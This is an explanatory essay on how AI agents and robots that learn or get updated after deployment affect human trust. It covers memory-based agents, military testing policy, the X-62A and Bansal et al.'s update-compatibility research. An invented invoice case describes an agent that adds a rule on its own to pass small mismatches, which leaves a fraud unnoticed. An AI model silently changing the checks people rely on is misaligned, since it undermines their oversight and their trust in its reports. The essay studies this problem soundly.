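# How learning after deployment affects human trust in autonomous teammates, and whether that trust transfers

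## Trust, reliance and machines that change after deployment

An autonomous teammate is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal it shares with people who depend on it. Examples include a warehouse robot that plans its own route around human pickers and a software agent that handles part of an office's paperwork. Many of these machines change after deployment, because they retain what they learn on the job or because the maker retrains or replaces them. Researchers ask whether such change erodes people's trust, and whether trust earned in one task, environment or partnership carries over to another, which is called trust transfer.

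In an invented case, an agent in an accounts department compares supplier invoices with purchase orders and flags every mismatch. By October the accountant who works with it has stopped opening the invoices it leaves unflagged. She has also approved dozens of flagged invoices that were a few euros out, nearly always because of delivery charges. One night a scheduled process finds that pattern in the agent's records and adds a rule to pass any difference under ten euros. In November a supplier starts adding eight euros to every invoice, and nobody notices until the quarterly audit. The agent has improved in one respect, because it wastes less of the accountant's time, but she still assumes that the sums match whenever there is no flag.

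### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a machine will do what is needed when the person is vulnerable to its failure. This follows the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is still the dominant one in the field. Reliance is the act of delegating to the machine, accepting its advice or leaving it unsupervised. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

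That chain starts with the person's mental model, their working beliefs about when the machine succeeds, when it fails and what it will do next. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The accountant's mental model fitted the agent's policy well in October, but it stayed the same when the policy changed overnight.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do in the situation at hand. People can trust a machine too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They can also trust it too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See, who recount both cases, also describe the temporal specificity of trust, which is high if trust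 follows moment-to-moment changes in what the machine can do and low if it follows only long-term changes. This matters for machines that learn, because a person whose trust changes slowly can be well calibrated while the machine is stable but badly calibrated a day after an update.

People can rely heavily on a chatbot even when they have little trust in it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. One, a business owner, kept using a chatbot after it promised her an investor presentation and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice told the researchers: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."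 The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using them because of such errors. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes the same pattern among students, who doubted the competence of AI systems but used them anyway. The students trusted human experts more but relied on them less, because they faced social barriers to asking for help.

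Trust also has sources other than the machine. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 studies and separated trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Dispositions vary widely. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. When a system learns after deployment, the most direct effect is on learned trust, because some of the user's experience with the system becomes out of date. Disposition matters most early on, when the user has little experience with the system, and it may well matter more again when the user hears that a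 new version has arrived.

### Why the measures disagree

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods of measuring trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Each captures a different part of the trust process, so a study's findings depend partly on which method the researchers chose.

Researchers use questionnaires to ask people about trust as an attitude. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, highlights a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale that McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications, along with a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers altered how trustworthy the system was. The short version suits studies of machines that change, because researchers can give it repeatedly during a session and detect rises and falls in trust that a single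 score at the end would miss. One weakness in wording is that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out.

Behavioural measures count choices, such as how often people delegate a task or switch to the machine's answer after first giving their own. These choices matter for safety, but they are ambiguous as evidence of trust. Two people can accept the same recommendation, one because they are confident in it and the other because a deadline is close. Workload and risk also affect whether people use automation, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023). To judge whether accepting advice was wise, researchers must also record whether each piece of advice was correct, so that they can tell over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting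 right advice). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that did this with objective metrics and kept 22 papers out of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who have not spent months working with a machine and so lack the shared experience that an update can disrupt.

Researchers also use physiological measures to estimate trust without asking people about it. Lower skin conductance is associated with higher trust in automation, and researchers also record brain activity with electrodes or scanners. But *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that a drop in skin conductance suggests lower mental load and less emotional arousal. A machine that made the job easier might therefore lower skin conductance without increasing trust.

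Some experimenters have found that self-reported trust and behaviour agree closely. Others have found such large gaps that one team, cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), coined the term "trust reliance paradox". The best overall estimate comes from *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), in which Patton and Wickens reviewed the correlations that earlier researchers had reported and found them quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as dependence did. If updates work the same way, a questionnaire will show a larger effect than a log of what people delegated, even when both come from the same participants.

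### Three ways a machine changes in service

Post-deployment learning is any change in a system's behaviour that results from new data after the system enters service. The change may happen during use, through periodic retraining, or when a new version replaces the old one.

AI agents built on large language models now learn during use, mostly without any change to the underlying model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and that praise or correction in a chat session does not change them. Instead, the agent saves notes, and its software adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the next task begins. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from Engram, a company that works on AI memory, calls this the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Because the model's action depends on its whole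 input, a new note can change the agent's policy while the weights stay fixed.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers a real counterpart to the overnight rule in the invoice example. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns (including preferences shared across a team) and reorganises its memory. Customers can let the process update memory automatically or inspect the changes before they take effect. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds an audit log and the option to restore an earlier version. If someone checked such a log, the accountant's employer could trace the ten-euro rule to the night it appeared.

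Memory of this kind makes agents better on the whole. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on a test of database questions in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, 2026). But the notes can be wrong. While playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building and got lost. In one run, dreaming checked the note against the session log and corrected it, and the agent reached the next town. Where the error stayed in memory, the agent kept doubling back and never got there.

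In periodic retraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights on new data and redeploys the system, so its behaviour changes in steps and is stable in between. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) discussed retraining every night for each user or team, which was still a prospect at the time. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses earlier abilities when it is trained on new material. Some developers doubt that such retraining will be needed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) reports that they expect a model able to hold months of work in context at once could learn a job without new weights.

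Replacement puts a different model in the same role. The new model may behave quite differently even if it has its predecessor's notes. In the *Pokémon* test, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept ten files and won four badges. A firm that replaces an agent's model therefore changes how the agent learns as well as how well it works, but staff may see only an update notice, much as they would after retraining.

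Robots mostly do not learn after deployment. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, told Global Times that the learned behaviour of many robots is largely fixed once training ends (*‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, 2026). The centre in that report opened on September 1, 2026, to explore robots that keep learning. Robots that produce their own training data while doing useful work also remain a goal. The chief executive of the robotics company Skild told Understanding AI that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it, and making it useful takes data (*Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, 2026). When a robot's behaviour changes, the person working beside it is therefore more likely to be seeing an update from the maker than something the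 robot recently learned on the job.

### Whether change costs trust or earns it

One argument that change erodes trust is that it makes a machine less predictable. Lee and See apply to machines an account of human relationships in which trust rests first on being able to predict what the other party will do, later on dependability, and finally on a more general faith. A machine that changes its policy removes the first basis for trust, possibly before the others have formed. Gabe Goodhart, who leads open AI architecture at IBM, made a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Goodhart added that a continuously learning model might behave differently for different users, which raises problems of security and consistency. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that even a machine that does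 its job can harm its human teammates by doing it in an unexpected or incompatible way, and counts their resulting insecurity as a harm in itself.

The opposing view is that people trust a machine because it gets things right, and a frozen machine repeats its mistakes. Goodhart also acknowledged this view, and spoke of models that "learn with you instead of being frozen in time". Supporters can cite IBM's *ALTK Evolve* (2026), a framework that turns an agent's past work into guidance for later tasks. It raised the agents' completion of realistic multi-step tasks by 8.9 points, and by 14.2 points on the hardest. The agents also became more consistent across variants of the same task, which suggests that learning need not make a machine less predictable. A machine that remembers a colleague's corrections may behave more as she expects the longer she uses it.

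The two camps partly mean different things by predictability. One means that the machine takes the same action in the same situation, and the other means that its results are reliably good. A person who only uses the results can accept a change of method, but someone who has to act around the machine, or who has stopped checking part of its work, also needs to know about the method. Each side also has less evidence than its arguments suggest. IBM's figures describe the agents' performance but don't measure anyone's trust, while the argument from predictability relies on studies of human relationships and of automation that didn't change. Konaev and colleagues observed in 2021 that research on trust had dealt far more with conventional automation than with autonomous systems or AI.

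Experiments on changing machines can test three things: whether trust falls, whether it should fall, and whether the team does worse. In November the accountant's trust has not fallen. It should have fallen for small differences only, since the agent catches large ones as well as before. The team saves hours but loses eight euros an invoice, and whether that leaves it worse off depends on how many invoices the supplier sends. Suppose she goes back to opening every invoice after the audit. Her trust has then fallen further than the agent's record justifies, and the department loses the hours it had gained. A researcher who collected only her trust ratings would see no problem in November and a serious one after the audit. The researcher would also need the agent's error rates before and after the change to judge whether the drop was warranted, and a measure of what the team got done to judge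 its performance.

That last measure differs from one study to the next. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings from one type hold for another. In one of their examples, a person and an AI use facial recognition to decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. A small change in the AI's policy might cause a few wrong decisions at the door, but on the mission it could disrupt the timing of everyone else's work.

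## Military proposals for teammates that keep learning

Soldiers may discover in combat that their software has changed. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) addressed this risk. It was produced by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. The study drew on briefings about military and commercial projects rather than on experiments on trust, so its remedies are best read as proposals.

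The board warned that machines that learn will outgrow their initial verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and does the job its users need. Those checks cover only the machine's behaviour at the time of the test. Later learning can make the machine behave in ways its operators don't expect, which may lead to what the board called "teammate surprise". The board's forecast made such surprises look likely, because it expected machines that learn by doing and by watching in the near term but thought that mutual predictability between people and machines might not come until the long term.

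Suppose a scout drone flies ahead of an infantry patrol and reports threats. For months it has searched the rooftops first. After a run of missions in which every threat came from a vehicle, it learns to search the roads first and often doesn't get to the roofs. When it reports nothing, the soldiers still assume the roofs are clear.

### A service record, a rehearsal and a running test

The Defense Science Board's first suggestion was to give human teammates a training history of the machine, which they could use much as colleagues use a soldier's service history and rank to judge what to expect. A drone's history might list forty missions on open roads and two in towns, which would give a sergeant good reason to doubt it in a town. She could not learn from the history that the drone now neglects roofs, because a list of experiences leaves out what the machine learned from them. People can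 guess what a colleague learned from a posting because they learn in similar ways, but the board acknowledged that a machine may reason very differently from a person. It also warned that an enemy could stage misleading situations to "mis-train" a system, and the history would list those encounters as ordinary experience.

An experiment with simulated drones suggests that such a record might help people judge how far to trust each machine. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. Half the conditions gave students each drone's accuracy in advance, along with feedback after every response. Students with this information matched their trust to each drone's accuracy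 more closely, but Shaw concluded that this did not lead to better performance. Because the students received the accuracy figures and the feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The drones' accuracy also stayed the same throughout, whereas a learning machine's record would become outdated as the machine kept learning.

The Pentagon now requires a different kind of record from software teams that use AI. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, they must log the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Engineers can use the log to trace a fault to its source, but someone would have to translate it into a statement about roofs and roads before a patrol could use it.

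The Defense Science Board suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together, so that each forms expectations based on the other's current capabilities. Soldiers who watched the drone head down the road during a rehearsal would notice its new habit without anyone having to describe it. Laboratory researchers have tried a more demanding version, in which a person and a robot learn together by swapping roles. But a rehearsal shows only the behaviour that its scenario triggers, so soldiers who practised in a village without tall buildings would not see the problem. What soldiers learn in rehearsal also goes out of date if the drone keeps learning afterwards.

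Practice can even make people trust a machine too much. Konaev and colleagues describe how a Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, 2003, and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired seconds later. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation, which their training had reinforced. The training had also given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery follows fixed rules, so these operators did not also have to cope with behaviour that changed after training. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) proposed stricter rehearsal, in which people train with the machine across many scenarios of varying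 difficulty. Scenarios chosen to make the machine fail would help its teammates learn when to doubt it.

The board's remaining remedy was to keep testing the machine throughout its service. It argued that nobody can exhaustively test software that learns, partly because the right answer may change with experience. It proposed starting with military logistics, where testers can easily score a plan by whether it fills an order with the stock available. Developers would release the software in small steps, run each version through simulated scenarios and track its scores over time. If users found a version's behaviour unacceptable, they could return to an earlier one.

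Such testing could show whether the drone still meets its standard, but it could miss the change that matters to the patrol. If the drone gets better at searching roads, where most threats are, its overall score rises even if it gets worse at searching roofs. Testers would catch this only if they scored roofs separately, which requires them to know what the soldiers have stopped checking for themselves. Going back to an earlier version also requires soldiers who have adapted to the new search pattern to unlearn it.

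The Defense Science Board described another technique that would address surprise more directly. On some systems, including the Navy's Aegis combat system, engineers had added a second processor that runs a new function alongside the live system, so the operator sees what the function would do before it takes effect. For the drone, a screen could show the old and new search routes side by side. The technique suits a ship's control room better than a patrol on foot, where there is little time to compare routes.

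Seven years after the study, Beyrodt (2023), a military tester, judged in *Test Design Policies and Practices* that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". Beyrodt instead proposed an initial operational test, meaning a trial under realistic conditions of use, followed by later rounds that repeat tests on the AI to see whether anything has broken. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, lists rapid changes in configuration among the reasons why testers struggle to generalise from any particular test. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the September 2026 instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and delivers software, which moves closer to the board's position.

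Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage continuous monitoring of AI systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But when the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, those from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system this way. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 under way, so the survey does not establish how common this is.

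### Learning within bounds, or freezing at deployment

The Defense Science Board left open whether a machine should learn in the field. In one arrangement, the machine keeps learning during missions within limits that people set, and only people may change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement. In the other, it carries out only the behaviour it learned in training.

Freezing keeps test results valid for longer, gives teammates a stable policy to learn, and stops an enemy from retraining the machine in the field. Aviation safety practice also favors freezing. Lyons and colleagues cite military and civilian standards which imply that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input. Adaptive flight software doesn't meet this condition because it changes its own parameters in response to flight conditions. The main drawback of freezing is that enemies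 adapt. If they move from the roofs to vehicles, a frozen drone keeps searching the roofs first until its maker sends an update.

Bounded learning avoids that delay, and engineers have some ways to enforce the bounds. Lyons and colleagues describe machines that check their own behaviour against coded constraints as they run, correct it if necessary and report to the operator. The Defense Science Board suggested giving a robot an onboard simulator, so that it could try out a command and confirm that the outcome breaks no rule before acting. Both techniques depend on well-chosen bounds. The board acknowledged that the limits of safe operation vary with the situation and may shift over time. Nearly ten years later, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) wrote in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that how to validate the range of conditions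 a system can handle was still an open research question, and that a system may have trouble detecting when it is near the edge of that range.

A deeper problem for trust is that a teammate can stay within its bounds and still surprise people, because bounds usually describe what is safe or lawful rather than what people expect. The drone could switch from roofs to roads without leaving its assigned area or breaking any rule of engagement. To protect the patrol, its designers would need a bound such as "search every roof before reporting", and they would write one only if they knew that the soldiers relied on the drone to search the roofs.

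Designers could also combine the two arrangements. The board favoured modular software with a core that changes slowly and outer parts that change faster. The drone's search order could then stay fixed while its recognition of vehicles improved with use. But better recognition might lead the drone to linger over roads and run out of battery before it reached the last roofs, so testers would still have to check the parts together. Lyons and colleagues also describe a study by the research organisation IDA that proposed counting structured learning as evidence towards a machine's certification, an approach the study called licensure. People already accept this for human pilots, who go on learning after they qualify, but they have far more experience of how pilots learn than of how machines do.

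Until designers can define limits on learning in terms of what teammates expect, it is safer to prevent the machine from learning between announced updates wherever people have to act around it. The case for learning in the field is stronger where people use only the results and can check them, as in the board's logistics example. The rapid upgrades the board also wanted could still surprise the crew, but each change would have a date, so someone could warn them beforehand.

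### How rarely defence researchers studied trust

Konaev and colleagues found little evidence on how military teammates respond to such changes. They drew on an analysis of fiscal year 2020 research budgets for the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The word "trust" appeared in only 18 of 789 research components on autonomy (about 2 percent) and 11 of 287 on AI (about 4 percent).

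The count is only a rough guide, because a budget entry may describe relevant work in different terms. Konaev and colleagues note that many entries mentioned reliability, transparency or robustness, which are related to trust but not the same as it. They think this is because trust is hard to measure, so defence researchers tend to improve the machine and expect trust to follow. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines and Assured Autonomy programmes are examples. Such a programme can produce a machine that adapts reliably without showing how its teammates will react.

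The researchers Heather Roff and David Danks apply the argument from predictability to weapons. They add that combat is a dangerous place for soldiers to work out the preferences of a weapon that keeps adapting.

Konaev and colleagues also counted trust transfer among the hardest problems for adaptive machines. A system may earn trust in a fixed, predictable setting and then be moved to a changing one, or be assigned to people who have never worked with it. The Defense Science Board had made the second case more likely by encouraging operators to adapt their own evolving copy of the software to their mission and style. A copy that suits one crew may surprise the next crew to use it.

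### What the weapons directive requires after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 version. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) examines these definitions in detail. A weapon's category depends on who selects the target, regardless of whether the weapon learns.

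Under the directive, a weapon that has passed its initial operational test must be verified and tested again after any further change. Testers run a regression test, which repeats earlier checks to confirm that critical safety features still work, and they examine any new operating state. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what can cause such changes. In 2016 the Defense Science Board noted that the 2012 version already recommended automated regression testing while acknowledging how hard it is to test every path through software that learns. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, described the 2023 revisions as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

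The rule is workable for a frozen weapon, which needs retesting only after an update. A weapon that learned on every mission might need retesting after every mission, unless its developers could show in advance that learning would never produce a new operating state. The directive therefore favours freezing in practice, although it does not ban learning in the field. It also only partly protects human teammates. If the scout drone carried a weapon, a regression test could confirm that its safety features worked but miss that it had begun to neglect roofs.

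Newer policy puts more weight on speed. Under a 2026 Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If a weapon learns, someone has to decide whether what it learned is a material change, and may need to test the weapon to find out.

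The directive is due to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing. The deadline passed in early September, but no news of a new version had emerged by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known.

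### The X-62A and its changing software

Horowitz also told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology stage, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. The best-known flights of machine-learned agents in a real fighter belong to that stage. They were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous systems and chose dogfighting as its first challenge. Under the plan that Konaev and colleagues described in 2021, agents would practise in simulation while fighter instructors monitored them. Once pilots found the agents trustworthy in that bounded setting, the scenarios would become harder and more realistic, and eventually move to full-scale aircraft. Each step thus relied on trust carrying over from an easier environment to a harder one.

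The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates. Machine-learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA and the Air Force reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers made the changes, so the X-62A is closer to a frozen machine with very frequent updates than to one that learns in the air. The line count doesn't measure how much the jet's behaviour changed between flights, because a long code change may leave its manoeuvres the same and new neural network weights can alter them without any change to the code.

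Safety pilots sat in the cockpit throughout and could take control from the agent, but by the same account they never had to during the dogfights. Lyons and colleagues had described relying on a human pilot to handle untested situations as the normal basis for certifying aircraft, and warned that this limits what autonomy can offer. Having a human backup also makes it harder to draw conclusions about trust. A pilot who can switch the agent off at once is less exposed to its failure than a pilot in another aircraft would be, so letting it fly is reliance but may take only a little trust. These were also test pilots, whose job is to fly aircraft that change.

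DARPA used a different aircraft, the L-29 jet trainer, for the trust measurements it described in 2021. A University of Iowa team fitted the jets with sensors that recorded a pilot's physiological responses. While the jet manoeuvred, the pilot worked on a separate battle-management task. The researchers compared the time the pilot spent on that task with the time spent looking outside to check on the aircraft, and took more checking as a sign of less trust. A second pilot in the front seat flew the jet by following the AI's cues, so that to the pilot behind, it seemed to be flying itself.

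Researchers can use this measure without interrupting the pilot with a questionnaire. But a pilot may also look outside out of habit, or fail to look because the task on the screen is difficult. The readings also came from the L-29, so they cannot show whether trust rose or fell as the X-62A's software changed. To find out, researchers would have to take the same measurements from the same pilots before and after an update, and note whether the pilots knew about it.

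### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force wants uncrewed aircraft to fly beside its crewed fighters. Konaev and colleagues explain that an earlier programme, Skyborg, envisaged cheap autonomous drones that would carry sensors ahead of the fighters and take risks that commanders would not accept for a pilot. The first two prototypes in the current programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, flew in 2025. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Neither has a cockpit, so neither can carry a safety pilot as the X-62A did. The person most exposed to a mistake may be the pilot of the fighter alongside, who is also flying their own mission.

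There is no public sign that either aircraft learns in flight. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Still, the safety standards and the retesting rule both give developers reason to load new behaviour on the ground. A fighter pilot would then get a new version between sorties, much as drivers do when a carmaker updates their driving software. That version might draw on another squadron's missions, since the Defense Science Board saw value in passing data from one copy of a learning system to another. The updated wingman could then behave in ways that its own pilot had never seen it learn.

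## A more accurate update that made the team worse

A person who acts on a classifier's advice can get worse results after the classifier becomes more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) with an online game that replaced each player's AI adviser halfway through. They also described the game in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), and Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), added detail on how the players learned. The adviser was a much simpler partner than a drone or a software agent, because it only made recommendations and the player made every decision.

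### The game and its payoffs

The players were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On a simulated assembly line, an adviser called Marvin labelled boxes one at a time as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The compute button represented a person doing the job herself, which takes time.

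Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first. A player who accepted every label would break even, because eighty gains of 4 cents equal twenty losses of 16. A player who always pressed compute would also finish on zero. To earn anything, players had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong. Its errors followed a rule based on visible features such as colour, shape and size. For example, it might fail on every blue square. The researchers told players how accurate Marvin was but not what the rule was. They also assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves, and their earnings depended on how well they learned when Marvin was wrong.

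Bansal traced the choices of one player whose Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she began to override it on small red circles, but she still made several mistakes on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on a small red one. Once she finally worked out that colour was irrelevant, she made the best choice every time.

Players found the rule harder to learn when they could see more features, and harder still when Marvin also made occasional errors that didn't follow it. In that last condition, the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to half. Real classifiers usually err in this messier way, so people probably understand their errors less well than these players understood Marvin's. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition in these learning experiments and excluded the bottom quarter to remove spammers. They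 may also have excluded some honest players who never learned the rule, which would make people look like better learners than they are.

### The update at cycle 75

In the main experiment, the game lasted 150 boxes, or cycles. At the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with an 85 percent accurate version. For one group of players, the new version's errors followed the same rule as before but were less frequent. A second group got what the researchers called a compatible update. Its error rule was narrower, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so the new Marvin made only errors that the old one had also made. The remaining group got an incompatible update, whose errors included boxes that the old Marvin had labelled correctly.

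Players scored higher with the compatible update than they would have with no update, but lower with the incompatible one, even though it made their adviser more accurate. The scores of players who got the incompatible update had climbed while they learned the original rule and then levelled off. After the update, they scored worse until they had learned the new rule.

The no-update score was partly an estimate. Bansal's team took it from the earlier learning experiments and extended it past cycle 75, assuming that players had nothing left to learn by then. If players were still improving, the incompatible update did more harm than the graph shows and the compatible one did less good. The comparison between the two kinds of update is firmer because both groups played all 150 cycles and ended with an adviser that was 85 percent accurate. The team presented these results as score curves, without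 a significance test.

### What ten new errors cost

Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version handled correctly that the new version also handles correctly. Bansal and colleagues wrote it as

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one and x is a case. A equals 1 if the version's recommendation for that case is right and 0 if it is wrong, and both sums run over all cases. The result is 1 if the update introduces no new errors and 0 if the new version is wrong on every case the old one got right.

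Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right. The new one corrects 15 of the 20 errors but gets 10 cases wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent. Only 70 of the original 80 are still right, so compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. Another update could also reach 85 percent accuracy by correcting five errors and introducing none, and its compatibility would be 100 percent.

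The table uses the game's payoffs to show the earnings per 100 boxes of a player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed. It gives her earnings while she still acts on that knowledge, and then after she has learned where the new Marvin fails.

| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings with old mental model | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 80% | – | $3.20 | $3.20 |
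| Fixes 5, breaks 0 | 85% | 100% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Fixes 15, breaks 10 | 85% | 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.40 |

Before the update, Marvin's 20 errors cost her nothing because she pressed compute on those boxes. She still does, so the 15 repairs earn her nothing. The ten new errors fall among the 80 boxes she accepts without checking. On each of them she loses 16 cents and misses the 4 cents she used to earn, so her total earnings fall by $2.00, from $3.20 to $1.20. Using what she learned about the old Marvin now earns her only 20 cents more than the $1.00 she would get by accepting every label. The steep penalty for mistakes explains only part of the loss. If a wrong label cost just 4 cents, her earnings would still fall from $3.20 to $2.40.

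The accountant was exposed in the same way, because the overcharges fell among invoices that she had stopped opening.

How long people keep a version also matters. After relearning, the player earns 20 cents more per 100 boxes than she did before the update, so she would need 1,000 boxes to recover what she lost on 100 boxes while her mental model was out of date. In the experiment, only 75 boxes remained after the update. Over those boxes, the more accurate Marvin could earn a perfectly informed player at most 15 cents more, which is less than she would lose by accepting a single new error. The design therefore made it hard for any incompatible update to pay off. A version might make up for the losses if it stays in service for years, but might never do so if the maker replaces it every month. Players also saw the result of each decision immediately, whereas the accountant had to wait for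 the quarterly audit.

The compatibility score counts all new errors equally, although some do far more harm than others. If the ten new errors had been on boxes that the player always checked, she would have lost nothing. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if the new version is still right in every case where a particular person rightly trusted the old one. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right everywhere the old one was, which makes it locally compatible for every possible user. They based the score on the global definition because a developer with many users can rarely track what each of them believes.

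### A training penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous version, so updates aren't automatically compatible. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three prediction tasks: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. For each task, they trained one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using both logistic regression and a small neural network. The extra data improved performance every time, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, logistic regression for hospital deaths, the new version got 60 percent of the old version's correct cases wrong. These figures may exaggerate the usual problem, because most updates to a deployed system involve a much smaller increase in training data.

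Their remedy was to change what the new version is trained to minimise:

L_c = L + λ_c · D, where D = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂)

L is the ordinary loss, which grows as the new version h₂ gives less probability to y, the correct label for case x. The expression 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old version h₁ labelled the case correctly and 0 otherwise. D, which the researchers call dissonance, is therefore the ordinary loss counted only on cases the old version got right. The developer chooses λ_c, the weight on D. In effect, training multiplies the loss by 1 + λ_c on those cases and leaves the others alone. Suppose the new version gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and λ_c is 1. The researchers used logarithmic loss, which here is 1.61 if the old version was wrong and 3.22 if it was right.

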